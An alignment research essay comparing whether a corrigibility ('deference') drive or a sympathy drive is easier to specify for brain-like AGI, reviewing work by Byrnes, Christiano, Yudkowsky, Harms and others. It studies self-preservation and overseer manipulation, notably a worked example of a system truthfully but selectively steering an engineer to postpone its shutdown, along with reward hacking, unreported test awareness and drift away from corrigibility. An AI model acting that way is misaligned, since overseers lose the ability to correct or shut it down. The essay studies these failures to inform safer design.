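Most of the evidence about these tools comes from language models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found patterns of activity in an open model for emotions such as happiness, anger and fear, and strengthening these patterns changed the model's responses. The July 2025 edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, reports that "persona vectors", which researchers derive from a written description of a personality trait, can reliably detect when a model is expressing that trait.

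This is encouraging for anyone hoping to label pain, but sympathy requires more than a pattern for an emotion. The same pattern might be active when the model adopts an angry tone, describes an angry character or answers an angry user, so a reward rule would also have to identify who is angry.

Results on intention are more mixed. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it, and built probes that detect the signal in real time. These probes are fairly close to a probe for "my overseer would object", although the signal could be about the scoring system and have little to do with what the developers want. However, the November 2025 edition of the same digest reports that it is hard to detect when a model is lying.

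Other tools don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe the original's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. Both copies get reward when the reconstruction is accurate. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They also included facts about users, such as gender or occupation, that a model could infer from the conversation.

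A deference drive would have to detect thoughts such as a belief about what a tester is up to. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so a plausible description may be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to check their case studies. An auditor has time for such checks, but a reward function doesn't, because it has to score every moment as it happens.

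A related tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, partly by discarding noisy data.

Researchers disagree about how fully people can understand trained networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled largely because of ordinary design flaws. Two of the largest interpretability teams have become less ambitious. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks toward solving specific safety problems.

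Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going well, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. They are increasingly needed because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

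A probe would need to be more reliable as part of a reward function than as a monitor. A monitor that misses one harmful plan in a hundred still catches the rest, but a probe in the reward function also determines which plans the system finds attractive. If the system thinks of 1,000 harmful but profitable plans, a probe with the same error rate will miss about ten, and the system will find those ten the most attractive.

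A brain-like AGI might be a little easier to probe safely than a language model in one respect. Reinforcement learning can change any of a language model's weights, including those behind the concept the probe reads. On Byrnes's account, a brain-like AGI learns its concepts by predicting what it senses, while reward changes what it wants. Reward would therefore put less direct pressure on the concept of pain to change, though it would still favour plans that the probe missed.

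The language-model results may not carry over in other respects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made both translators from copies of the model they studied, which works because that model can already write. A brain-like AGI might learn a lot before it learned to talk, and it would keep learning after the programmers finished labelling it.

### Building the concept in by hand

The third method is to write the concept into the system before it learns anything. Byrnes calls this the "evolved modularity" approach, after the evolutionary psychologists who think the genome does something similar in people. He suspects it doesn't really make sense for emotions. Emotions are easy to list, but the harder and larger task is connecting each one to sights, sounds and situations, and the system has to learn those connections. A programmer can write a rule for screams and grimaces, but not for every way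 a friend's text message might show that she is miserable.

This method suits parts of deference better than it suits sympathy. The overseer's identity is up to the designers, so they can define her as whoever holds a certain cryptographic key, and they can define a particular signed message as "stop". Neither rule needs a learned concept. Sympathy has no equivalent rules, because whether a person is in pain doesn't depend on how the designers define pain.

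But these rules cover only what the overseer has said. To act on what she would want, the system must predict her reaction to plans she hasn't seen, and this prediction depends on almost everything it has learned about her and the world.

Some researchers hope to find a concept precise enough to keep its meaning whatever the system learns. Byrnes doesn't consider this hopeless, but he says he knows of no concept that would stay precise in every future the system could bring about, be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect the world from rogue AI.

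### When to stop labelling

If one of these methods gives the system a labelled concept of pain, or of its overseer's objections, its designers must then decide whether to keep updating the system's reactions as it continues to learn. The same choice arose with Hugh's approval.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes points out that designers can't stop a brain-like AGI from updating its beliefs without crippling it, but they could stop it from updating its desires, or allow those updates only in certain situations.

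If the updates continue, the system's desires match the reward more and more closely, including its errors. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, a system rewarded for positive feedback may learn to kidnap people's families to get it.

If the updates stop too early, the desires stay attached to concepts that keep changing, which is called under-sculpting. Byrnes imagines a system whose designers have made it want to be corrigible. It considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith, a plan that fits some of what it associates with corrigibility and conflicts with the rest. A person would think it over and repeatedly consult their social instincts. A system without such instincts might form a preference more or less at random, or stop caring about the matter.

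Byrnes thinks people underestimate this danger because terms like "human flourishing" and "helpfulness" partly mean "good". When someone asks whether a strange new situation counts as flourishing, they are really asking how they feel about it, so the concept always seems to give a sensible answer. One reader was less worried, pointing out that Claude models already reason well about fairly unfamiliar scenarios using moral intuitions they picked up in training. Byrnes had argued in a footnote on a similar point that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so many scenarios that sound strange aren't new to a language model, whereas the modern world would be new to an ancient Egyptian.

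Selective updating, as in his account of compassion, is meant to avoid both dangers. In 2025 he thought that pausing certain updates might be a large part of why human social drives don't make people ruthless. He retracts this in the 2026 *Notes*, where he says that pausing alone produces things like phobias and risk aversion, and that someone spares the aliens because of a reward that depends on believing the aliens are happy. That makes it even more important to label the right concept.

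The dilemma seems less serious for sympathy if the labels come from the agent's own feelings. Its own pain keeps supplying new examples for as long as it runs, so the concept can change without losing its connection to the label. The agent also can't easily improve its score through persuasion, because pain sensors don't respond to arguments. It may still find unwelcome ways to make people feel good, though, and it might not recognize a human mind running as software, with no face or voice, as a person. Much of the advantage disappears if programmers label the concepts with interpretability tools, because somebody then has to decide whether to keep relabelling. Byrnes names this as the main problem with the method he prefers.

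With deference, fresh labels must come from the overseer, whose mind the system can influence. If labelling stops, she loses some of her control. A key and a signed stop message would keep working for a while, but "stop" may become ambiguous once the system runs as thousands of copies that share their work.

Some designs for deference can't use selective updating. One example is the "corrigibility transformation", which aims to give an AI a goal that keeps it useful while leaving people able to shut it down. A reader of *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) noted that it works only if the AI optimizes its reward. Such a system would be at the over-sculpted end of the range, where errors in the labels do the most damage.

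Deference has an advantage if the drive is already working. Byrnes expects an AGI to resist changes to its desires by default, just as someone campaigning for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. A system that loves its friends might refuse an update that could make it love them less. A deferential system should accept the update if its overseer asks for it, because the drive rewards accepting correction. It can also ask her about a case its concepts don't cover, though her answer is another label it could influence.

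Byrnes describes a related dilemma about values. If designers lock in a belief, such as that torture is bad, they make the system more predictable but brittle, and they may rule out moral progress. If they lock in nothing, they can't tell what goals it will end up with. Designers of a deferential system can leave most such questions to people, but they still have to decide whether to lock in deference.

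Designers could postpone some of these problems by restricting what the system does. Byrnes's truth-seeking AGI would only read and talk, so it wouldn't release new technologies that changed what its concepts applied to. But he points out that a system can also change its concepts drastically just by thinking about philosophy.

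## Whether deference can be defined without a definition of manipulation

A deferential system that only reads and talks can still escape correction by changing its overseer's mind. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* gives the example of an AI that doesn't want to be off. It could disable its shutdown button or talk the human out of wanting to press it. Few people would call the AI corrigible in either case, but in the second case the button still works, and the AI would obey a stop order if anyone gave one.

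A signed stop message doesn't help here, because the system can persuade the overseer not to send it. Nayebi adds a rule against saying anything false, which would block crude deception, but the system could still persuade the overseer using only true statements.

Suppose the engineer plans to shut the system down at six o'clock. In one case, the system truthfully tells her that shutting down now would leave a valve on a gas line open, and she waits until morning so that a technician can close it. In another case, the system has noticed that she worries about her job. It truthfully mentions her director's enthusiasm for the solar cell and a rival laboratory's progress but leaves out the odd log entries that made her want to shut it down, and she again waits until morning.

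Both conversations contain only true statements, and both keep the system running for another night. Most people would call the first conversation advice and the second manipulation. A deference drive that allows the first and prevents the second needs a way to tell them apart.

### Tracing an act back to someone's will

Byrnes thinks people make this distinction with a theory of free will that is false. His argument runs as follows:

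1. People treat their own feelings as properties of things, as when they call birthdays exciting. They do the same with surprise. If something keeps surprising them, unpredictability seems to be part of its nature, which is why animals and cartoon characters seem alive.
2. Sometimes the details are surprising but the result isn't. Nobody can predict exactly how a man will reach for his coffee, but he will end up sipping it. Observers conclude that he wants the coffee, and they treat this want as a starting point with no cause of its own.
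3. People think of themselves in the same way. The self that wants things seems to be the ultimate cause of what it does, and any earlier cause seems to reduce its freedom. Byrnes can feel slightly "puppeteered" by ghrelin, a hormone that an empty stomach releases.
4. To judge an act, people trace it back to the will it started from. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and the person presses it, the press traces back to Bob, so Bob manipulated them.

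On this view, a corrigible system is one that lets important events start from its overseer's will and not its own. Byrnes adds that people also tend to call influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they don't.

If a system's reluctance to manipulate people depends on a concept of uncaused will, that reluctance may stop affecting its plans once it understands people well. Byrnes expects a capable AGI to end up with mostly true beliefs, and nothing in the world corresponds to an uncaused will. The better the system can predict the engineer, the more clearly it will see that even her deepest desires result from her biology and circumstances. Byrnes compares its position to that of someone balancing a pile of rocks, who has no notion of letting the rocks fulfil themselves.

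One reader objected that deception can be defined without free will. By this reader's definition, an AI deceives someone if it uses falsehoods or partial truths to give them wrong beliefs, and they act on those beliefs in a way that serves the AI's preferences. Byrnes replied that he discussed free will mainly to show that a precise definition of manipulation might not exist. People can be confident that socks exist without being able to define one, but he doesn't think they can be equally confident about manipulation.

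The reader's definition covers lies and many half-truths. It doesn't cover a speaker who leaves someone with accurate beliefs but different desires.

Understanding something better also doesn't always make the old concept useless. Byrnes mentions temperature, which physicists still use even though an all-knowing observer could track every particle instead. A system might keep a concept of manipulation because it helps predict when people will feel wronged. But the system could know exactly what people call manipulation and still not mind doing it.

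### The reply that people manage anyway

Humans use this flawed concept too, and some of them are reliably helpful, a point Byrnes takes seriously. A young AGI might develop the same intuitions about free will and accomplish a lot before those intuitions caused any trouble. Similarly, the moon seems to follow people as they walk at night, but a NASA engineer who has that impression can still calculate lunar trajectories correctly.

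But the engineer calculates the trajectories correctly by ignoring the impression and using physics. An AGI that came to understand people as well as the engineer understands physics would plan with its accurate model of them, but its concept of manipulation is part of its inaccurate model.

Byrnes also observes that people who learn to predict and influence others mostly use the skill and describe it favourably, as in the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. He expects an AGI to do the same, nudging people toward what it wants while telling itself that it is giving them helpful advice.

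This is too harsh on people, since many could manipulate a trusting friend and don't. But their restraint may come mostly from affection or pride, which would support copying social drives more than adding a separate drive to defer.

Byrnes has also considered making an AGI bad at manipulation, like a brilliant engineer who is socially clueless. He thinks a sufficiently capable system would eventually learn to understand people.

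### Testing the rules on two conversations

If the ordinary concept is unreliable, designers could try to replace it with a precise rule. The table applies several candidate rules to the engineer's two conversations.

| Rule for the system | Warning about the valve | Speech that plays on her worries |
|---|---|---|
| Say only true things | Allowed | Allowed |
| Leave her plans and values as they would be if it did nothing | Penalized | Penalized |
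| Leave only her deeper values as they would be if it did nothing | Allowed | Allowed |
| Move her toward what she would conclude after ideal reflection | Rewarded | Depends on what she would conclude |
| Have no stake in what she decides | No reason to give it | No reason to give it |
| Change the world as little as possible | Penalized | Penalized |
| Leave its own future prospects unchanged | Penalized | Penalized |
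| Do only what she would approve of beforehand | Allowed | Penalized if she would see through it |

The only rules that can separate the two conversations are those that depend on the engineer's own judgement, real or idealized.

### Comparing her with someone the system left alone

Harms admitted in 2024 that he could not formally separate counsel from manipulation. As a stopgap, he proposed penalizing both. His formula compares the overseer's values with what they would be if the system did nothing:

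corrigibility = gain in her power × similarity of her values in the two cases

Similarity ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Harms leaves the exact measure open, but one simple choice is the share of probability that the two cases have in common. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the overseer will care a lot about pigs if the system stays silent, and a 60% chance if it tells her harrowing stories about farms. The overlap is 0.2 (she cares a lot) + 0.4 (she doesn't) = 0.6, so telling the stories reduces the system's score by 40%.

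That discourages the system from changing her values but does not rule it out. If doing so also let the system double her power, its score would rise by 20%.

Harms pointed out that the rule would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the problem was worse, because plain facts can change what a person wants. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Harms replied that he meant terminal values, the things someone wants for their own sake. The system could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell him intense stories about suffering pigs in order to change how much he cares about pigs.

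Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated the flaw, but he still can't use the rule. His most promising ideas for giving a brain-like AGI a goal work only for certain goals, such as those that are simple and concrete, concern people's feelings, or have a correct answer that code can roughly calculate. The difference between a plan and a terminal value is too abstract for any of these ideas to work.

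Harms's distinction also permits the warning, but it permits the speech too, because the engineer still values her career and her safety as much as before and only her plan has changed. The other factor in the formula might rule out the speech, because the speech makes her decision depend less on what she values. But that factor uses the measure of power that Harms has since disavowed.

Inaction is a strange standard if other people are trying to influence her. If a cult would recruit her when the system did nothing, the rule compares her with a cult member, and the system keeps its similarity score high by making sure she joins. Harms accepts that the original rule has this problem and suggests comparing her instead with how she would be if the system froze for just one minute, which is roughly how she is now.

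That would let the system protect her from the cult, but it might also let it change her gradually. If it shifted one millionth of the probability each minute, similarity would stay at 0.999999, yet over a year the shifts could add up to about 0.53, so the designers would need to keep a running total.

### What she would conclude with unlimited time

A second baseline is the view the overseer would reach after reflecting for as long as she liked in good conditions. Byrnes gives no formula, but a simple one would be:

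score = distance from her ideal view before talking − distance after talking

A positive score counts as counsel and a negative one as manipulation. The warning scores well because anyone reflecting carefully would want to know about an open gas valve.

Byrnes doubts this baseline because a person might go mad if they reflected forever, and it isn't clear that most people would end up with true beliefs. He also notes that such a system might not be corrigible in the present. If it predicts that the engineer, after endless reflection, would want it to keep running, then talking her out of shutting it down counts as counsel. The simple formula would even reward a lie that led her to the right conclusion, since it measures only which conclusion she reaches.

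Another reader described, with low confidence, a more elaborate proposal from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The system considers every action it could take and the future version of its user that each would produce. It takes an action only if those future selves, taken together, approve. For example, an advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who saw it would want a universe full of paperclips. Most of the user's future selves would never have seen it. They could ask an honest AI what the advertisement led to and would be horrified, so the system wouldn't show it to the user.

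This improves on asking only the self who saw the advertisement, but the answer depends on how much weight each future gets. Suppose one experience would make her care one point more about cats, and no experience would do the same for dogs. If the futures with and without that experience count equally, she ends up caring half a point more about cats. The proposal doesn't determine which weighting is correct. The reader expected the proposal to fail for very superintelligent systems if it relied only on future humans.

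Demski suggests replacing "manipulation" with the idea of a legitimate change of mind. Many people refuse heroin even though they know trying it would make them want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. He would train a fast, capable system to predict how people's opinions would change through a slower process they trust. Byrnes found the word "legitimate" helpful but thought it stood for a complicated mixture of desires.

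### Having no stake in her decision

The designers could instead make the system indifferent to what its overseer ends up wanting. For the shutdown decision, this means:

expected score if she decides to stop it = expected score if she decides to let it run

The compensation scheme for shutdown is meant to achieve this. A system indifferent to shutdown gains nothing by exploiting the engineer's worries, so its designers don't have to define manipulation. Byrnes says this approach fits ordinary intuitions well and has much to recommend it.

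Unfortunately, the system also has no reason to mention the valve. If the designers make it care about gas leaks, it will no longer be indifferent to whether she waits until morning.

Byrnes rejects indifference for a related reason. He doesn't think his truth-seeking AGI could explain unfamiliar ideas well unless it cared whether people understood them. A good teacher notices a student's confusion and looks for a better explanation. That is a deliberate effort to change the student's beliefs, and changing people's beliefs tends to change their desires.

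One reader proposed that the system try to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments without trying to influence their conclusions. It would tell the engineer about the valve, check that she understood, and leave the decision to her. This seems to be the most promising version of indifference, but the system would still have to choose which evidence to present, and it could mislead her by leaving things out, as the speech about her job does.

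Another reader would let AIs influence people's beliefs mainly on questions those people had asked, and the AIs wouldn't consider what people would do with the answers. An AI could sometimes volunteer a concern, but openly, for example by leaving a note explaining it. An engineer could probably teach a system this procedure more easily than she could define manipulation, but the procedure wouldn't stop the system from writing its notes selectively.

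How much a definition of manipulation matters depends on the system's job. Byrnes needs an adviser that can change people's minds about superintelligence. But a system that designs solar cells could just answer technical questions and leave warnings about gas valves to a separate alarm. For that kind of work, designers could define a limited kind of deference without defining manipulation, provided they could make the indifference work.

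### Low impact and attainable utility

Changing what people want tends to have large effects, so a penalty on large effects might discourage manipulation. But if the penalty measures how much the world changes compared with doing nothing, it also discourages good advice. For example, the warning about the valve has a large effect because it prevents a gas leak.

Attainable utility preservation, which Nayebi adapts for one of his objectives, measures impact differently. In its basic form, designers give the system a set of test goals and penalize any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

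penalty = sum over test goals of |score it could reach after acting − score it could reach after doing nothing|

Byrnes dismisses this family of ideas in a sentence, saying that it treats agents as freely choosing and ignores what causes their choices. That seems too quick in the case of shutdown. Suppose the system could score 10 points on each of three test goals by running overnight, but none if it were off. Both conversations keep it on, so both incur a penalty of 30. The rule would therefore discourage the system from talking the engineer out of a shutdown, without needing a theory of her will.

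But it would discourage the warning just as strongly. It might also fail to discourage manipulation that didn't affect the system's own prospects, such as turning the engineer against a colleague.

### Letting the overseer draw the line

Byrnes also discusses an approach that he regards as giving up on a precise definition. The system would learn which kinds of influence people, including its overseer, consider good or bad, and act accordingly. As with Hugh's ratings, the judgement has to come beforehand.

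The reader who thought deference might be easy to specify well enough favours a version of this. The overseer tells the system not to do anything she would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. If the system is fond of pink ponies and admits that it keeps emphasizing how wonderful they would be, she can tell it to stop. If it really wants to follow instructions, it will use its full intelligence to avoid manipulating her, so she doesn't need to supply a separate manipulation detector.

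Another reader replied that a system with even a slight desire for ponies could steer her away from asking the awkward question, or arrange for somebody else to ask it. It could find methods that she wouldn't recognize as manipulation at the time but that would appall her if she saw the whole plan in advance. The first reader answered that such a system would not really want to follow her instructions. That is true, but then her instruction works only in a system that already defers to her, so programmers can't learn from it how to make one.

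Byrnes's own objection is that the system could gradually shift people's standards, just as it could influence an overseer's approval.

### Wentworth's argument that a natural concept exists

Although these rules fail, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments that a good rule probably exists. A general intelligence solves a large problem by breaking it into smaller ones, and it may pass each to another copy of its problem-solving machinery. One copy could often achieve its subgoal more efficiently by overwriting another copy's subgoal, but if the copies did this all the time, the system could never carry out a complicated plan. Any general intelligence that works this way must therefore have a method to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural method, and that people may already use it without knowing.

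He and David Lorell had illustrated a similar idea with a restaurant kitchen. A chef who cares only about one chocolate cake can leave the kitchen wrecked, but a chef who is baking the cake for the sake of the restaurant puts the eggs back where the other chefs can find them.

Another reader gave an everyday example. Someone who needs to buy food will happily set a reminder, but won't seriously consider making himself vomit so that he is hungrier and buys more. Something keeps the smaller goal from overriding everything else he cares about.

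Byrnes doubts that human minds contain modules as separate as those Wentworth describes. For example, someone drying a wet sweater before going out still has the goal of looking nice at the back of their mind, so they notice that the dryer's hottest setting would shrink it. An AI would likewise keep its overseer's preferences at the back of its mind and drop any idea that would bother her. Byrnes says many people already treat this as the obvious plan. The plan also brings back the idea of an imagined judge, along with its difficulties.

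Wentworth calls his own argument "frustratingly non-constructive", because it gives reason to think a solution exists without showing what it is. Even a complete solution might not apply to an AGI and its overseer. The chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, whereas an AGI and its overseer share a goal only if the designers have already given the AGI the right one. A subgoal also has a definite purpose within a larger plan, but people are often still deciding what they want.

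The solution might also be hard to use in a reward function. A brain could keep its subgoals in order without a concept of doing so, just as it controls breathing in people who have never heard of the brainstem. A programmer who wanted to reward "not manipulating" would still have to find or create a concept of that in the world-model.

### Whether prosocial drives avoid the problem

Byrnes became interested in manipulation while working on prosocial drives. He relies on Approval Reward to stop a sympathetic system from, say, putting everyone on heroin against their wishes. But the system can influence people's wishes and the norms it takes pride in following.

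Suppose people would object if the system shifted their norms toward accepting heroin by more than 1 point a year on a 100-point scale. It could still shift them 50 points in 50 years without anyone objecting. This could happen without the system intending it, if its desire for people to feel good slightly affected its advice each year. Byrnes worries that a steady desire for an outcome will eventually override a desire to follow norms that can change, though he also says it might be fine.

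In his optimistic case, Byrnes imagines the system noticing that it keeps pushing people in one direction and thinking this is wrong. One reader supported this view by noting that most people know heroin would feel good but still refuse it, and would object to anyone who tricked others into taking it. Byrnes accepts that the system might object to its own behaviour, but he can't tell how likely this is.

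The problem also affects the idea of rewarding a system for empowering people. Byrnes read Cannell as hoping that an AGI would learn what it means to avoid being manipulated itself, then extend this to humans. Byrnes objected that an AGI that wants paperclips has a simple reason to protect that desire, which would teach it little about helping people who don't yet know what they want. Cannell replied that this wasn't quite his view. He agreed that manipulating humans might turn out to be the best way to empower them, but said that any solution to alignment would face such trade-offs, as parents do with their children.

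Cannell is probably right that no approach completely avoids the problem of defining manipulation, but the problem arises at different stages for the two drives. Programmers could write the reward circuit that Byrnes proposes for sympathy and approval without a definition, because the circuit never has to calculate whether anyone is being manipulated. They could then hope that the system learns to dislike manipulation from the people whose approval it wants, as many children do. For a deference drive, the specification itself has to include stopping the system from talking its overseer out of a shutdown. Designers therefore have to define manipulation in the reward function or find a human judgement that can stand in for the definition, unless they can make indifference work and accept a system that gives little advice.

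## How exact each specification has to be

No programmer will write either drive perfectly. If a rough version of one drive works nearly as well as an exact version, that drive is easier to specify, even if its circuit is harder to find.

### From kindness to compulsory happiness

Sympathy Reward can go wrong even if programmers copy it exactly, because it makes an agent want people to feel good by whatever means. This desire can lead a person to take soup to a sick friend. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a hypothetical superintelligence with the same desire and nothing to restrain it, which might keep everyone on a permanent heroin drip or replace humanity with whatever kind of matter feels the most pleasure. Byrnes can think of worse futures, but he wants people who like their ordinary lives to be able to keep them.

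Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, so the outcome depends on how strong each reward is. He finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to work out than those of sympathy, and the effects of the two together harder still.

### Whether some middle strength must work

Byrnes's pessimist fears that the desire for people's pleasure will win in the end. The optimist replies that extremely strong sympathy would override everything else and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so there should be a range of strengths in between at which sympathy does something important without taking over. The pessimist says this argument isn't airtight but accepts it, adding that it doesn't help much if nobody knows the right strength.

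The pessimist concedes too easily that sympathy has a safe range. Such a range exists only if sympathy becomes useful at a lower strength than the one at which it becomes dangerous. Similarly, many chemicals do nothing at a tiny dose and kill at a huge one, but don't cure anything at any dose.

Suppose an agent multiplies other people's pleasure by a strength *s* and adds the result to its other rewards. Comforting a friend gives her 2 units of pleasure, but the effort lowers the agent's reward by 1 unit, so the agent does this only if *s* is above 0.5. Drugging someone against their will lowers the agent's reward by 20 units, because the agent imagines how appalled people would be. These numbers are invented.

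| Pleasure from the best available drug | Agent refuses to use it if *s* is below | Strengths that give both comfort and restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.5 to 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.2 | None |

The safe range shrinks as the agent gets better at producing pleasure, and then disappears. A setting that passed every test could therefore fail once the system invented a better drug. Programmers might prevent this by capping the reward from any one person's pleasure at 10 units, which would keep the range in the first row open. So the shape of the reward matters as well as its strength. (A capped system might still want to create more people to please.)

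The optimist also argues that humans have both drives, and that normal people wouldn't force anyone into a machine that simulated a blissful life. This is better evidence because it comes from working examples whose drives vary in strength. But no human can produce overwhelming pleasure in a whole population, so the evidence mostly concerns the first row of the table.

The pessimist suspects that humanity will drift toward artificial bliss in the long run anyway. The optimist answers that nobody steers human culture, whereas a single superintelligence could plan ahead. It might see its life as a story and take pride both in being kind now and in bringing about a good future. The pessimist objects that these two aims will sometimes conflict, and that nothing ensures the AI will care enough about the future. Byrnes concludes that the balance could fail in practice but isn't impossible in principle.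 That seems right, though programmers would have to set the balance for conditions that nobody has observed.

### Who counts

A sympathy drive also has to respond to the right beings. Byrnes worries that the system might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, or that it might divert resources from people to the welfare of teddy bears.

In humans, the innate detectors for faces, voices and so on reliably produce concern for family members and none for bacteria, but the cases in between vary. Some people care about the feelings of flies, and someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start caring about them after reading a blog post or because their friends do. Byrnes speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the Near East before a gradual change around 1300–800 BC, which might explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them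 to visit other idols. If he is right, much the same innate circuits can produce very different ideas of whose feelings matter.

At this scale, even a low error rate is serious. A system that recognized 99.9% of people as people would be indifferent to about 8 million of the 8 billion alive. The errors probably wouldn't be random, and might mostly affect people whose faces or voices were rare in the training data.

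Caring about teddy bears could make a capable system dangerous, because it will look for easy ways to increase its reward. If it registers a bear with a stitched smile as a happy friend, it can increase its reward much faster by mass-producing bears than by improving human lives.

Programmers have some advantages, such as being able to test detectors on millions of pictures and recordings. Byrnes would tune the system to care about people and not animals, and he expects animals to do well anyway, because most people want them treated well when that requires no sacrifice. Approval Reward might also correct some mistakes. If people objected to the system's fondness for bears, it would have a reason to reconsider, much as people change their minds about bees when their friends do.

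### The same circuits in a different life

A system with an exact copy of a kind person's social circuits might not become kind, because what it learns to want also depends on its experiences.

People need one another because they have bodies, and in Byrnes's theory this need helps them form friendships and value compassion. A program that runs on a server and needs little from anyone could fail to learn to do either unless its programmers found substitutes for that need.

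Upbringing matters too, as changing attitudes to slavery suggest. A loving family isn't enough, as people who have raised wolves or chimpanzees at home have found. Byrnes thinks that raising an AGI in one would probably work if it had the right innate drives, but he doubts that this is practical. A system that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could get 20 years of experience in about a week, but not if it had to wait for people to answer. Competition would therefore push companies to replace most of the family life with videos, even though videos can't train the wish for approval, which is the drive that is supposed to restrain sympathy.

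People also grow up among equals who can criticize or punish them. Byrnes's pessimist thinks people may need occasional contact with others who could catch them misbehaving in order to stay kind, since people's thinking and behaviour deteriorate in isolation and when they have unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. If people do need such contact, the optimist adds, the need may come from a setting that programmers can change. But Lee is only one example, and he still had to deal with colleagues, voters and neighbouring countries, whereas a superintelligence might have no equals.

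Byrnes expects that no AGI will resemble humans in every respect, so designers won't be able to predict its behaviour just by looking at people. They will need a detailed theory of how innate drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which he compares to a textbook that nobody has written. Without such a theory, even a sensible-looking change to the innate drives could backfire. For example, he thinks a sense of fairness might develop from the same innate reactions as jealousy, in which case an AGI without jealousy might not care about fairness.

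### A system that helps to correct itself

Deference might need less precision, because a roughly deferential system could help people fix its remaining faults. Christiano made this argument in a 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*. Most agents want any successor they build to share their own preferences, including the mistaken ones, but a corrigible agent wants its successor to share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better.

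Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that designers only have to get close enough, just as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. He contrasts this with an agent that defers because it shares its overseer's long-term values and expects deference to serve them. If their values differ even slightly, agent and overseer can become adversaries. A prosocial AGI could have the same problem, accepting correction from people it loves until it thinks a correction would be bad for them.

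The argument works well for some errors. Suppose the system wrongly believes that the engineer wants a cheap solar cell when she wants a durable one. She corrects it, and it changes the design. But if the system has learned to treat whoever holds her key card as its overseer, and a thief steals the card, it will help the thief "correct" it.

One commenter compares such a system to a space probe that can be reprogrammed only by radio. Engineers can change almost anything, including the language the probe takes instructions in, but if they upload broken software, the probe will stop responding to all signals.

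The system can therefore be wrong about most of what its overseer wants, but to be safe it has to be right about who she is, what counts as correction, and what counts as manipulating her. The same three concepts make a deference drive hard to specify.

### Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's objections

Christiano thinks a system could learn the essential concepts easily, since even a rough model of a person is enough to predict that she wants her robot's off button to work and doesn't want the robot to lie to her. Yudkowsky suggests that this seems easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replies that recognizing a deception is easier than inventing one, so a system clever enough to mislead its overseer should be able to predict that she would object to being misled.

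This is a good answer about what the system would know, but the system could know that she would object and still not care. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current AIs have to understand concepts such as honesty very early in development, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Natural selection could not point human motives at reproductive success in this way. Concepts might also come too late to shape the motives of a brain-like AGI that starts from random settings, unless its programmers let it learn about people before they turned on the deference drive.

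Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than human values as a whole. But he thinks training on human-labelled examples is very unlikely to find it, because deference is an unnatural way for a mind to work. He also warns that an AI might seem corrigible while less intelligent than humans, then behave in some extreme way when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. He therefore wants a principle simple enough for people to formalize and check.

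Christiano hopes that corrigibility will be built into the way the AI reasons, and doesn't expect the AI to consult a principle like this. He grants that learned corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar conditions. This is a large concession because, as *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* points out, the whole point of corrigibility is that it should carry over to new situations and more capable systems.

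Byrnes objects that a corrigible system might stop being corrigible as it learns. He would accept that it would stay corrigible if developers could measure corrigibility perfectly and kept training the system to increase it. But corrigibility depends on motives, which nobody can measure well enough, so the system has to monitor itself. Each new thing it learns might weaken that monitoring, its desire to be corrigible, or its understanding of what corrigibility means.

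He gives the example of an AI that adopts its supervisor's attitudes. When it learns that she adores her best friend, it begins to care about the friend too. It then imagines that she might someday try to hurt the friend, and resolves to obey her except in that case. The AI is no longer corrigible, even though the change began with loyalty to her.

A critic replied that this kind of drift could affect a system with any goal. Byrnes agreed, but said he raised it because people seemed to think that corrigibility solved the problem. His objection therefore removes an apparent advantage of deference but doesn't favor sympathy, since a prosocial system could drift in the same way.

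Another participant distinguished the claim that a corrigible system will stay corrigible from the claim that a partly corrigible system will help people complete the definition of corrigibility. A designer with a rough specification needs the second claim to be true. The participant found it less plausible than the first, because a system with an incomplete definition might not try to fill in what is missing.

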